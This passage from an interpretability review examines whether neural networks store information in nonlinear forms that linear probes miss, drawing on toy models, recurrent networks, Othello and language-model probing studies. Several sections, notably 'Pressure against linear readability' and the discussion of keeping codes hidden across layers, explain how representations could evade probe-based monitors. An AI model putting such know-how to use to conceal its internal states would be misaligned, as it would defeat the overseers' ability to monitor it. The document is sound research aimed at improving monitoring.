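### Codes that nothing reads yet

Another objection concerns how training could get started. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, attribute to Gorton (2026), in *What would non-linear features actually look like?*, the claim that nonlinear features are hard to use in models that read their features linearly. They prove a version of it for a small network that predicts a target from some core features and one further feature $z$. An edit has removed the direction that carried $z$, but a nonlinear trace $h_{\text{odd}}$ remains, which changes sign with $z$ and has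 zero covariance with it. Let $\beta$ be how strongly the target depends on $z$, and $\delta$ the derivative of the squared-error loss with respect to the prediction. If the network has already fitted the core features exactly, $\delta$ averages $-\beta z$ for a given input, so for any linear readout $w$

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\, w^\top h_{\text{odd}}] = -\beta\, w^\top \mathbb{E}[z\, h_{\text{odd}}] = 0$$

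The left-hand side is the training signal for reading the trace. It is zero because the covariance is zero, which is also why a linear probe fails.

A nonlinear layer above can use the trace, but training has to build the decoder, which slows learning. In a simplified model, the benefit is proportional to $pq$, where $p$ is the strength of the code and $q$ is the strength of its decoder. Under gradient descent, each then grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start at 0.01, they reach full strength, 1, after about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of time. A linear encoding whose reader already has strength 1 reaches full strength after about 1 unit. By then, the linear encoding has removed most of the error that would have driven the slower code to grow.

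Fel and colleagues tested the linear case by removing the nonlinear block above the edit. A small neural network probe still recovered $z$ well ($R^2 = 0.93$), but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50. With the block in place, accuracy stayed at 0.80, close to the best possible. Both results come from a single training run of a toy network.

Gorton's argument therefore applies fully to networks whose later parts are linear. In an ordinary transformer, it implies a delay, and only if the later layers start out insensitive to the code. They usually start with some sensitivity, because hidden units with random weights already respond to combinations of features.

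### XORs as a by-product

Those mixed responses also make nonlinear codes easier to detect. For two bits that are each $\pm 1$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a + b + ab)$$

so a unit that reads both bits for any purpose writes their product into its output. The bits themselves are still in the stream, and a linear probe after that layer can subtract them and recover $ab$. The network has made the XOR linearly readable without anything in training having called for it.

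Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested whether linear probes could detect XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were statements about which country a city is in. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half were negated. At layer 14, linear probes recovered with almost perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, an XOR with no obvious use. The XOR varied much less than the name or the negation did. Among the principal components, which rank directions by how much the activations vary along them, the negation appeared along the first and the name along the third, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

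Chance does not explain the result. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a probe for "Alice or not" achieves anyway. But the effect does not always appear. One commenter on the post combined the names with the sentiment of product reviews in a different model, and got above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, the XOR probe beat 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

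Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, describes a circuit that would produce such by-products. He trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU units to make the AND of every pair of 100 inputs linearly readable, with three inputs active at a time. Every unit ended up reading every input, with a weight of roughly $+0.1$ or $-0.25$ and no discernible pattern in which input got which. For any two inputs, now coded as 0 or 1, the units fall into four classes. Class $A$ has positive weights on both, $B_1$ only on the first, $B_2$ only on the second, and $C$ on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference, their outputs are:

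| Inputs | $A$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ | AND: $4(A - B_1 - B_2 + C)$ | XOR: $\tfrac{20}{3}(B_1 + B_2 - 2C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any function of the two inputs. Producing the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as those for a single input. Newgas argues that this is why ordinary probes tend to find the basic feature rather than an XOR that happens to match it on the training data.

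A first layer with random weights gave a similar readout, which seems to conflict with the result from Marks's shuffled model. Input quality probably explains the difference. Newgas gave each feature its own clean input, and another commenter on Marks's post found that random ReLU networks made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

By-products make it harder for a network to keep a code hidden. A linear probe may miss a two-bit code at the layer that writes it, but once any later unit mixes the two bits, a probe after that unit can detect the code. To keep it hidden for many layers, the network would have to avoid mixing the bits in any hidden unit until the layer that uses them. Training the same linear probe at every later layer would test for this. Parities of more bits are harder to detect, because the number of unit classes doubles with each input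 and Newgas notes that the error grows quickly. His circuit also needs sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active at once, training started to find cruder solutions.

### Limited room

The usual training loss does not depend on whether an intermediate layer is linearly readable. Fel and colleagues observe that training does not favour one feature over another if both lower the loss equally well. Linear changes of format do not affect the loss because, as *Toy Models* explains, one can multiply word embeddings by any invertible matrix, put the inverse into the next weights and get an identical model. A linear probe still works after such a change because it can learn the new directions. A nonlinear change takes hidden units to undo, so training will favour such a change only if it brings some benefit in return.

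Saving space is one such benefit, though how the network packs its features depends on how often they occur. *Toy Models* trained a network to fit five features into two dimensions, with each feature absent 80% of the time. The four most important features shared two axes, two to an axis, with one feature on each axis pushing the activation in the positive direction and the other in the negative. Two features on the same axis are present together only 4% of the time, so a linear probe can usually tell them apart.

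Features that are present half the time cannot share an axis this way, because "both" and "neither" would land on the same point. Two such bits, $s$ and $m$, still fit on one axis if it has four levels, say $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$. If the levels follow counting order (00, 01, 10, 11), the average position is $-1$ when $m=0$ and $+1$ when $m=1$, so a linear probe partly detects $m$. But a decoder for $m$ must then output low, high, low, high along the axis, which takes three ReLU units. Storing $s$ as the sign and $m$ as the distance from zero hides $m$ completely from a linear probe, and decoding $m$ then takes only two units, as in the earlier single-axis example.

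A small text classifier examined in *One axis and two features* packs two features by sign and magnitude in this way, and the concentric code for token position in recurrent networks also relies on magnitude. It is less clear whether large language models face the same pressure. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough for a nonlinear decoder. For 100 active features out of a million, that is about 920 times a constant, and linear decoding needs more. But every feature in that result still has its own direction, so a linear probe would still detect it, though imprecisely. The classical nonlinear decoders also solve an optimisation problem for each input, which *Toy Models* notes is far more than one network layer can do.

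Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to expect nonlinear codes in narrow networks that have frequently active features and several layers to decode them. In a wide model with sparse features, overlapping directions are a better way to save space. An experimenter could test this by holding a network's width fixed and varying how often its features occur. Linear probes should fail to detect some features when they are frequent and detect them again when they are rare.

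### Pressure against linear readability

Training can also penalise the linear format itself. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* warned that optimising a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations. The growth rates above suggest that this would happen if the trainer kept finding and deleting the linear encoding. Networks normally learn the linear encoding because it grows faster, but repeated deletion gives the decoder for the slower, nonlinear code time to develop. In the toy network of Fel and colleagues, a new linear encoding grew back each time when deletions were at least 20 steps apart, but the nonlinear code took over when they were 10 or fewer steps apart.

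## Small networks in which the encoding can be fully examined

In a small network trained on a simple task, a researcher knows which variables the network has to track and can test a proposed encoding by editing it. Researchers have found nonlinear storage in two such networks, one that repeats sequences and a text classifier designed as a puzzle. Three other cases look similar but have different explanations: a transformer had not yet computed its answer, image classifiers relied on traces of the researchers' editing, and researchers had probed an Othello-playing transformer for the wrong labels.

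### Recurrent networks that store order by magnitude

A recurrent neural network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker that ended the input, the network had to output the same tokens in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. At the marker, all the network's information about the sequence was in the hidden state, so it must have used what was stored there. The smallest network, with 48 numbers in its hidden state, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly. A network with 64 repeated 97%, and those with 128 or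 more repeated practically all of them.

A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, $z_t$ is a list of "gate" values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. A gate near 1 overwrites the old value and a gate near 0 keeps it. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different times, which left each token in coordinates of its own. In the 64-number network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

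Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation", and they built a simplified model to show how it works. Each token has its own vector. The first token enters at full strength and each later one at 0.4 times the strength of its predecessor, so after the tokens B, D and A the state is

$$h = x_B + 0.4\,x_D + 0.16\,x_A$$

The network then unpacks the state one layer at a time:

1. The largest part of the state is $x_B$, so the output layer picks B.
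2. The network receives B as its next input and subtracts $x_B$, which leaves $0.4\,x_D + 0.16\,x_A$.
3. Now D dominates. The network outputs D, subtracts $0.4\,x_D$, and only A remains.

With a scaling factor $\gamma$, all the later tokens together can add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the current one. This ratio has to be less than 1, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the ratio is 0.67. All five simplified models that Csordás and colleagues trained repeated new sequences perfectly.

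On the real GRUs, which have hidden states of 64 numbers, a linear probe that had to output the whole sequence at once scored 1%, and an MLP probe scored 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time, with a learned scale for each position, scored 97%. The MLP probe, although nonlinear, failed almost as badly as the linear one because it could not work in steps as the network does.

These scores understate how much a linear probe can read from the code. A guess at a single token is right 3.3% of the time, so a score of 1% must count complete sequences, and a probe could read the first token well and still score close to zero. In the simplified model, the average state contains $0.16\,x_A$ for sequences with A in third place and $0.16\,x_D$ for sequences with D in third place. The class means differ at every position, so by the equal-means theorem onion codes are not linearly guarded, and a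 linear probe always does somewhat better than a constant guess. Onion codes are still hard for a linear probe to read because the third token moves the state by only 0.16, while the first token, which the probe cannot subtract, moves it by 1.

To find out which format each network used, Csordás and colleagues edited the hidden state in three ways. Two of the edits assume a linear format. They use *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the state and assigns the rotated coordinates to positions in the sequence. Copying one position's coordinates from a run on another sequence should then change the output at that position only. One version looks for a separate subspace for each token and the other for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third edit assumes an onion. To replace token $a$ with token $b$ at position $j$, it computes

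$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_b - e_a), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + c$$

Csordás and colleagues fitted the token vectors $e$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ while the GRU stayed frozen. The edits produced the intended sequence this often:

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
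| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled (onion) edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removed the exponential decay, the onion edit fell to 21%.

The onion edit also works on the large networks, whose probes and subspaces are plainly linear. Csordás and colleagues think this is because gates in the large networks also close in order, so a scaled edit can imitate them. A successful onion edit is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on an onion code. The small networks differ from the large ones in that both linear edits fail on them.

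The small networks may use an onion because they lack space for a linear format. A linear format has to keep roughly 300 combinations of token and position apart, and 300 separate directions fit in a state of 1,024 numbers but not in one of 64. An onion needs only 30 directions. But a control experiment suggests that lack of space is only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues trained the same GRUs without feeding their outputs back, which makes the peeling impossible. At 64 numbers, these networks still repeated practically every sequence. A linear probe read 89% of the sequences, and the edit for pairs succeeded 95% of the time. So a 64-number state can hold the sequence in a linear format, and training produced the onion when feedback made it easy to decode. Only the 48-number network struggled without feedback. The control also shows that the search for subspaces can find them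 in a small network if they exist.

An onion representation works only for information that the network will read in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. A transformer would have less need for such a code on the repeat task, because its attention heads can look back at the original tokens.

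### A text classifier built as a puzzle

The small text classifier mentioned earlier, which stores two features on one axis, comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained the classifier and told readers that all but one of its eight features have their own directions after a certain layer. Readers had to find the exception and work out how it was encoded. Because the classifier was built for a puzzle, it is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a code, but it illustrates how a researcher can identify one.

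A frozen language model turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP turns those into eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text is a question or mentions a food, a person or a country. All eight answers are right more than 95% of the time. The layer examined here is the second, which outputs 64 numbers. Each layer takes input only from the one before it, so the answer about countries can depend on the text only through those 64 numbers.

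For seven features, a linear probe on this layer scores an AUC of 0.995 or more, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For "country", the linear probe scores 0.487, but an MLP probe scores 0.987. The diagnosis starts with simple explanations and moves to more complicated ones.

No XOR, AND or OR of two other features reproduces "country". Across all 21 pairs, the best match agrees with it on only 51.2% of texts. If one had matched, the layer would not have needed to store "country". Assigning each activation to the nearer of the two class means also fails, with 49.5% accuracy. This test adds little to the linear probe, because comparing distances to two points is itself a linear rule.

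The length of the activation is more informative. Texts that mention a country tend to have shorter activations, and length alone gives an AUC of 0.79. This suggests that "country" depends on distance from a centre, but more along some directions than others. A quadratic probe can identify these directions, and it reaches an AUC of 0.973 even when restricted to the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The quadratic part of its score is $x^\top A x$, where each eigenvalue of the matrix $A$ is the weight given to squared distance along its eigenvector. One eigenvalue, $-8.47$, is more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Because it is negative, the score for "country" falls as the activation moves away from zero in either direction along that axis.

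That axis is close to the direction for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. No other feature's direction exceeds 0.4. The squared position along the food direction alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the position gives "food" and its distance from zero gives "country", with texts that mention a country lying near zero. Each of the four combinations of the two features occurs between 365 and 386 times in the data, so the classifier isn't relying on a correlation between them.

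In an idealised version, let $f$ be $+1$ if the text mentions food and $-1$ if not, and let $c$ do the same for countries. The position on the axis is then

$$f(2 - c) = 2f - fc$$

which takes the values $\pm 1$ when a country is present and $\pm 3$ when it is absent. The axis holds the food bit plus the product $fc$, which is the XOR of the two features. This may be why another solver of the puzzle described "country" as an XOR with "food". Among texts that mention food, a linear probe could read "country" from this axis, and it could do so again among texts that do not, but with the opposite sign. In the full dataset the two cancel.

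This is nonlinear storage rather than an unfinished computation, because by the second layer the classifier has already separated texts that mention a country from those that don't, and squaring one number recovers the result. Since the layers form a chain, we know that the later layers use this activation, but not that they read "country" from the food axis in particular. A direct test would move an activation towards zero along that axis, without crossing zero, and check whether the "country" answer changes while the "food" answer stays the same. At least one solver reported confirming the XOR description causally, using distributed alignment search.

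### A transformer that had not yet computed its answer

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on several such rules, including one in which a cell's new value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray mainly wanted to know whether a transformer could work out a case of the rule that its training had never directly shown it, and with longer training 47 of 60 runs did. Gray also trained linear probes on the activation at each cell:

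| What the probe reads | Embedding | After layer 0 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **XOR of the three cells** | 51.6% | 56.8% | 98.4% |
| **The cell itself** | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| **Left neighbour** | 51.6% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| **Right neighbour** | 51.5% | 75.3% | 75.8% |

After layer 0, a linear probe for the XOR does little better than chance, yet the network later computes the XOR almost perfectly. The activation at this point fits the description "used but not linearly decodable", and a researcher could easily report it as a hidden encoding.

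The other rows suggest a simpler explanation. The embedding of a cell contains only that cell's own value, so no probe of any kind could find the XOR there. Layer 0 then adds information about the neighbours. The score of 75% for each neighbour is what a probe would get if layer 0 had copied in only their sum. Half of the time the sum is 0 or 2, which reveals both neighbours, and the other half it is 1, so the probe can only guess. The sum and the cell's own value are enough for the next layer to compute the XOR, which depends only on how many of the three cells are 1. A few ReLU units can compute the XOR from that count with the zigzag described earlier for parity.

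After layer 0, the network most likely holds the inputs to the XOR but has not yet computed the result. A monitor at that layer would miss nothing the network had already computed, and the same linear probe finds the result one layer later.

Gray's causal tests are consistent with this reading but do not prove it. In two networks, removing layer 0 reduced accuracy on the withheld case to 20.5% and 13.1%, and removing layer 1 reduced it to zero. Gray also fed the networks inputs with the neighbours flipped and patched in activations from the correct run. Patching restored accuracy to at least 98.6% at every depth, including the embedding, so this test cannot show where the XOR is computed. Gray proves that a single transformer layer is enough for any rule of this kind, and the ablations removed whole layers without separating attention from MLP. Layer 0's MLP may therefore have computed part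 of the XOR.

### Image classifiers and the traces of erasure

Quirke and Belrose edited training images so that simple statistics no longer revealed the class, then trained new networks on them. The LEACE edit gives every class the same mean image. The stronger QLEACE edit also equalises the covariances, which by the moment-matching theorem means that no linear or quadratic predictor beats a constant guess. QLEACE shifts and stretches the images in each class differently, and the stretching leaves traces in them.

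Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255 and averages 127.5 in both of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 60 in one and 30 in the other. To give both a standard deviation of 45, the edit shrinks the first class's deviations from the average by a quarter and stretches the second's by half. Both classes had the same limits before the edit, but afterwards the first class's values can be at most 96 from the average, while the second's can be up to 191 from it. Any value more than 96 from the average therefore identifies the second class. Such values are rare for any one pixel, but an image has thousands of pixels where one could occur.

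Quirke and Belrose measured how hard each dataset was to learn by the area under the learning curve, where a lower number means that a network reached a low error with less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with normalised pixels, the results were:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
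| LeNet (an early convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 (a vision transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

QLEACE made learning harder for the two simpler networks, as intended, but ConvNeXt learned far faster overall than on the original images, which Quirke and Belrose call "backfiring". ConvNeXt and Swin both learned very slowly at first. Late in training, after about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Swin's figure in the table is still high because the measure includes the slow start.

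Comparison with the label-free version indicates that the extra information came from the class labels. The label-free version removes only part of the quadratic information, but it applies the same transformation to every image, so it cannot add information about the class. ConvNeXt improved only slightly with this version, and Quirke and Belrose attribute that improvement to an effect like data augmentation.

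Backfiring shows that ordinary training can produce a decoder for information that no linear or quadratic predictor can extract. The long delay also fits the earlier argument that a nonlinear code is slow to learn. But the researchers' editing had put this code into the images, so the networks only had to learn to decode it. Backfiring is therefore much weaker evidence that a network would create such a code for its own later layers.

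Whether a network could use the traces also depended on the data. MLPs with two or three layers failed to use them on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on CIFARNet, another set of photographs. A researcher who used one of the failed MLPs as a nonlinear probe would have wrongly concluded that the class information was gone.

### The Othello transformer and the choice of labels

The Othello-playing transformer introduced earlier once looked like the best example of nonlinear storage in a trained network. *Emergent World Representations* describes an eight-layer model with 512 numbers in each activation, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares and the best nonlinear probe on 1.7%.

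The researchers also ran a causal test, using gradient descent to change the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one stone as the opposite colour. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average with the edit was as low as 0.06. The researchers concluded that the representation appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

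Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model with the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier. Their best linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 98.7% for the best nonlinear probe on the old labels. They also changed a stone's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient edit.

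Squares were empty 53% of the time, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every stone would be right on about 76% of squares. The original linear probes for colour peaked at 79.6% in the first study and 75.0% in the second. This suggests that they detected the empty squares but almost nothing about colour, as expected of linear probes if colour was encoded as an XOR.

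The causal test could not reveal the mistake either. At any given move, all of one player's stones have the same colour, so an edit that turns a black stone white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The gradient edit may have worked by pushing the activations along the linear direction that Nanda and colleagues later found. A successful edit shows that later layers use whatever it changed, but describing the change in terms of colour or in terms of "mine" and "yours" can fit the result equally well.

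Nanda and colleagues found another result that could be mistaken for a hidden encoding. From about the middle of the game, the model often predicted moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where linear probes decoded the whole board correctly. They suggest that late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, the model has simpler ways to predict moves and may not need the full board. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it was still using the board.

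In principle, relabelling could explain away BlueDot's "country" feature too. Like colour in Othello, "country" is a product of two other features, "food" and the XOR of "food" and "country". A researcher could treat the XOR as the real feature and "country" as only derived from it. Nanda and colleagues accept that the choice of a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

A less arbitrary way to choose is to look at how the later layers use the information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which stones belong to the player and which to the opponent. The Othello model therefore never needs to compute a stone's colour. BlueDot's classifier, however, has to output whether a text mentions a country, so its later layers must decode that feature from its nonlinear form.

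When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, a researcher can use the within-class probes described earlier to test whether the label is a product of other features, for example by training a separate linear probe on each player's turns. The choice of labels matters for monitoring even when the network stores everything linearly. A single linear probe for black stones would fail on the Othello model, but a linear probe for ownership, combined with the move number, would give the colour of nearly every stone.

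## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on pretrained models

Researchers don't know in advance which variables a pretrained language model represents or how it stores them, so they look for nonlinear storage by training a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and comparing their scores. The nonlinear probe often scores somewhat higher, but it rarely succeeds where the linear probe is near chance, and some of its advantage can come from computation that the probe itself learns.

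### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in six languages. They trained the probes on annotated sentences to predict each word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural) from the residual stream. Their linear probe was a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and their main nonlinear probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units.

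Linear probes for inflection scored about 90% or more on English at every depth, and halfway through each network the MLP probes scored within two points of them. Lemmas become harder to decode in deeper layers. In BERT Base, the linear probe's score fell from 86% at the start of the network to 51% at the end, and the MLP's fell from 91% to 63%. Li and Subramani conclude that models store word identity linearly in early layers and increasingly nonlinearly in later ones.

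Their figures support only part of this conclusion. Averaged over the 20 models with English results, the MLP's lead over the linear probe on lemmas is zero at the start of the network, 5 points a quarter of the way through, 9 points at the middle and 6 points at three quarters. In the last layer, the MLP is 8 points behind. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, the MLP scored 7.5% and the linear probe scored 53%. On Chinese, the MLP did worse than the linear probe at the middle layer in five of six models.

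This MLP could do worse than the linear probe even with unlimited data, because it has to distinguish thousands of lemmas using only 64 numbers, while the linear probe uses the whole activation. The linear probe was also trained to minimise squared error, and the MLP to minimise cross-entropy. The gap between them therefore reflects these differences as well as nonlinearity, and could understate or overstate how much information is stored nonlinearly.

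### Control tasks

Li and Subramani also checked how much each probe could learn by memorising. They used the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. Adding it back in reverse gives the accuracy on the arbitrary labels, shown here for the middle layer:

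| Model | Lemma, linear | Lemma, MLP | Arbitrary labels, linear | Arbitrary labels, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 66.5% | 80.8% | 53.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.7% | 84.4% | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 85.7% | 65.0% | 77.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86.5% | 82.3% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.0% | 90.1% | 49.3% | 80.5% |

Qwen2.5 1.5B has one of the two largest gaps between the probes in the study. Its MLP probe beat the linear probe by 29 points on lemmas, but by 31 points on meaningless labels. At the middle layer, the MLP was less selective than the linear probe in all 20 models. Li and Subramani infer that much of the MLP's extra accuracy comes from memorisation, except on Turkish lemmas.

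For lemmas, the control task cannot separate memorisation from nonlinear storage. It gives each word an arbitrary label, so a probe has to identify the word to predict the label. If a model stored word identity nonlinearly, the MLP would outperform the linear probe on both the real and control tasks, as it did. The control works better for inflection. At BERT Base's middle layer, the MLP gained less than one point over the linear probe on the real labels and about 15 on the arbitrary ones, so it used its additional capacity to memorise.

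Even if nonlinear storage explained the whole gap between the linear and MLP probes, it would be odd to call word identity hidden. The word is part of the input, and a linear probe at the middle layer still picks the right lemma out of thousands more than half the time. These experiments also do not test whether later layers use the information that only the MLP can decode.

### Numbers

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number. An MLP probe had no clear advantage over a linear one. When they pushed activations along the linear probe's direction in six middle layers, the model's answer increased 73% of the time, so the model uses at least some of the information the probe detects.

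The linear probe was imprecise, however. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of them. The correlation can be strong despite these errors because the base-2 logarithms of the values span about 30 units in this dataset, and a 1% error is only 0.014 of a unit. The MLP did no better, but this is weak evidence that the activations hold nothing more exact, because it had only about 7,200 training examples and, on the 7-billion-parameter models, roughly a million weights.

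More recent studies recover exact numbers with probes designed for a different format. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on the embeddings of number tokens and almost always recovered the integer with very high accuracy. The same probes scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared probes at every layer of six models, and probes designed for numbers stored as sine waves did best. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), some probes recovered a model's answers to three-digit problems from its deeper layers, but linear probes did poorly.

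This looks like the gap that Zhu and colleagues failed to find, but a probe for circular features can be linear in the sense that matters here. The circular probe in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) maps an activation $x$ to two numbers, scales the result to length 1, and picks the closest of $m$ evenly spaced directions $a_k$ on the circle:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{a_k^\top W^\top x}{\lVert W^\top x \rVert} = \arg\max_k\; a_k^\top W^\top x$$

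The circular probe's scaling divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change which score is highest. The probe therefore makes the same choices as a linear classifier with $m$ outputs and restricted weights. A linear regression with a single output cannot represent digits arranged in a circle, where 9 is next to 0. If a ten-output linear classifier also fails where a circular probe succeeds, it is probably because the classifier has many more weights to learn from the same data.

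The circular probe detects structure already in the embeddings rather than creating it. It identified a number's last digit 84% of the time on embeddings from a model trained on nine-digit addition, but 11% of the time, about chance, on embeddings from a model trained on three-digit addition.

The same reasoning extends to whole numbers. Suppose the activation holds $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ for several periods $T$, like a clock with several hands. A linear classifier can give each candidate $m$ the score

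$$\sum_T \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (n-m)}{T}\right)$$

because this expands into a weighted sum of the stored sines and cosines. The score is highest at $m=n$, as long as no other candidate matches on every hand.

### Days of the week

The best-known circular features represent the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Their intervention experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

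A linear classifier can distinguish seven points on a circle, but a poorly chosen linear probe will get some of them wrong. If the days are numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday and spaced evenly around a circle, the best single-output linear regression predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A linear classifier with seven outputs can instead score each day by the cosine of the angle between that day and the activation, which is 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other. Engels and colleagues agree that such features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

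Positions between the days on the circle might still carry information, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues reported that early times shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but stating a time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. The later layers' responses changed little near each day and rapidly between days. So the later layers seem to use little information from this circle beyond which of the seven days it is, and a linear probe with seven outputs can read that.

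Lee and colleagues list the published counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis by the shape of the representation. What a linear probe can do with each one is a separate question, which the shape often answers:

| Feature | Shape | What a linear probe can do |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B | Circle | Read the value, with one output for each |
| Numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B; the periodic table in Llama 3 70B | Spiral | Read the position along the axis and the angle around it |
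| Token order in small GRUs | Onion | Beat guessing, but rarely recover a whole sequence |
| Handwritten digits in DINOv2; the token "an" in GPT-2 Large | "Centroid affinity" | The shape alone does not settle it |
| Rarely mentioned relations, such as company and CEO, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B | None found | Unclear, because the model may not represent them |

None of these examples demonstrates a linearly guarded concept. The onion representation comes closest, but it occurs in small recurrent networks, not in a pretrained language model. Linear decoders do fail outright in some other cases. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 5 of 72 combinations of model and task in which an MLP probe recovered the model's answer but linear decoders did not.

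### Probes that compute the concept themselves

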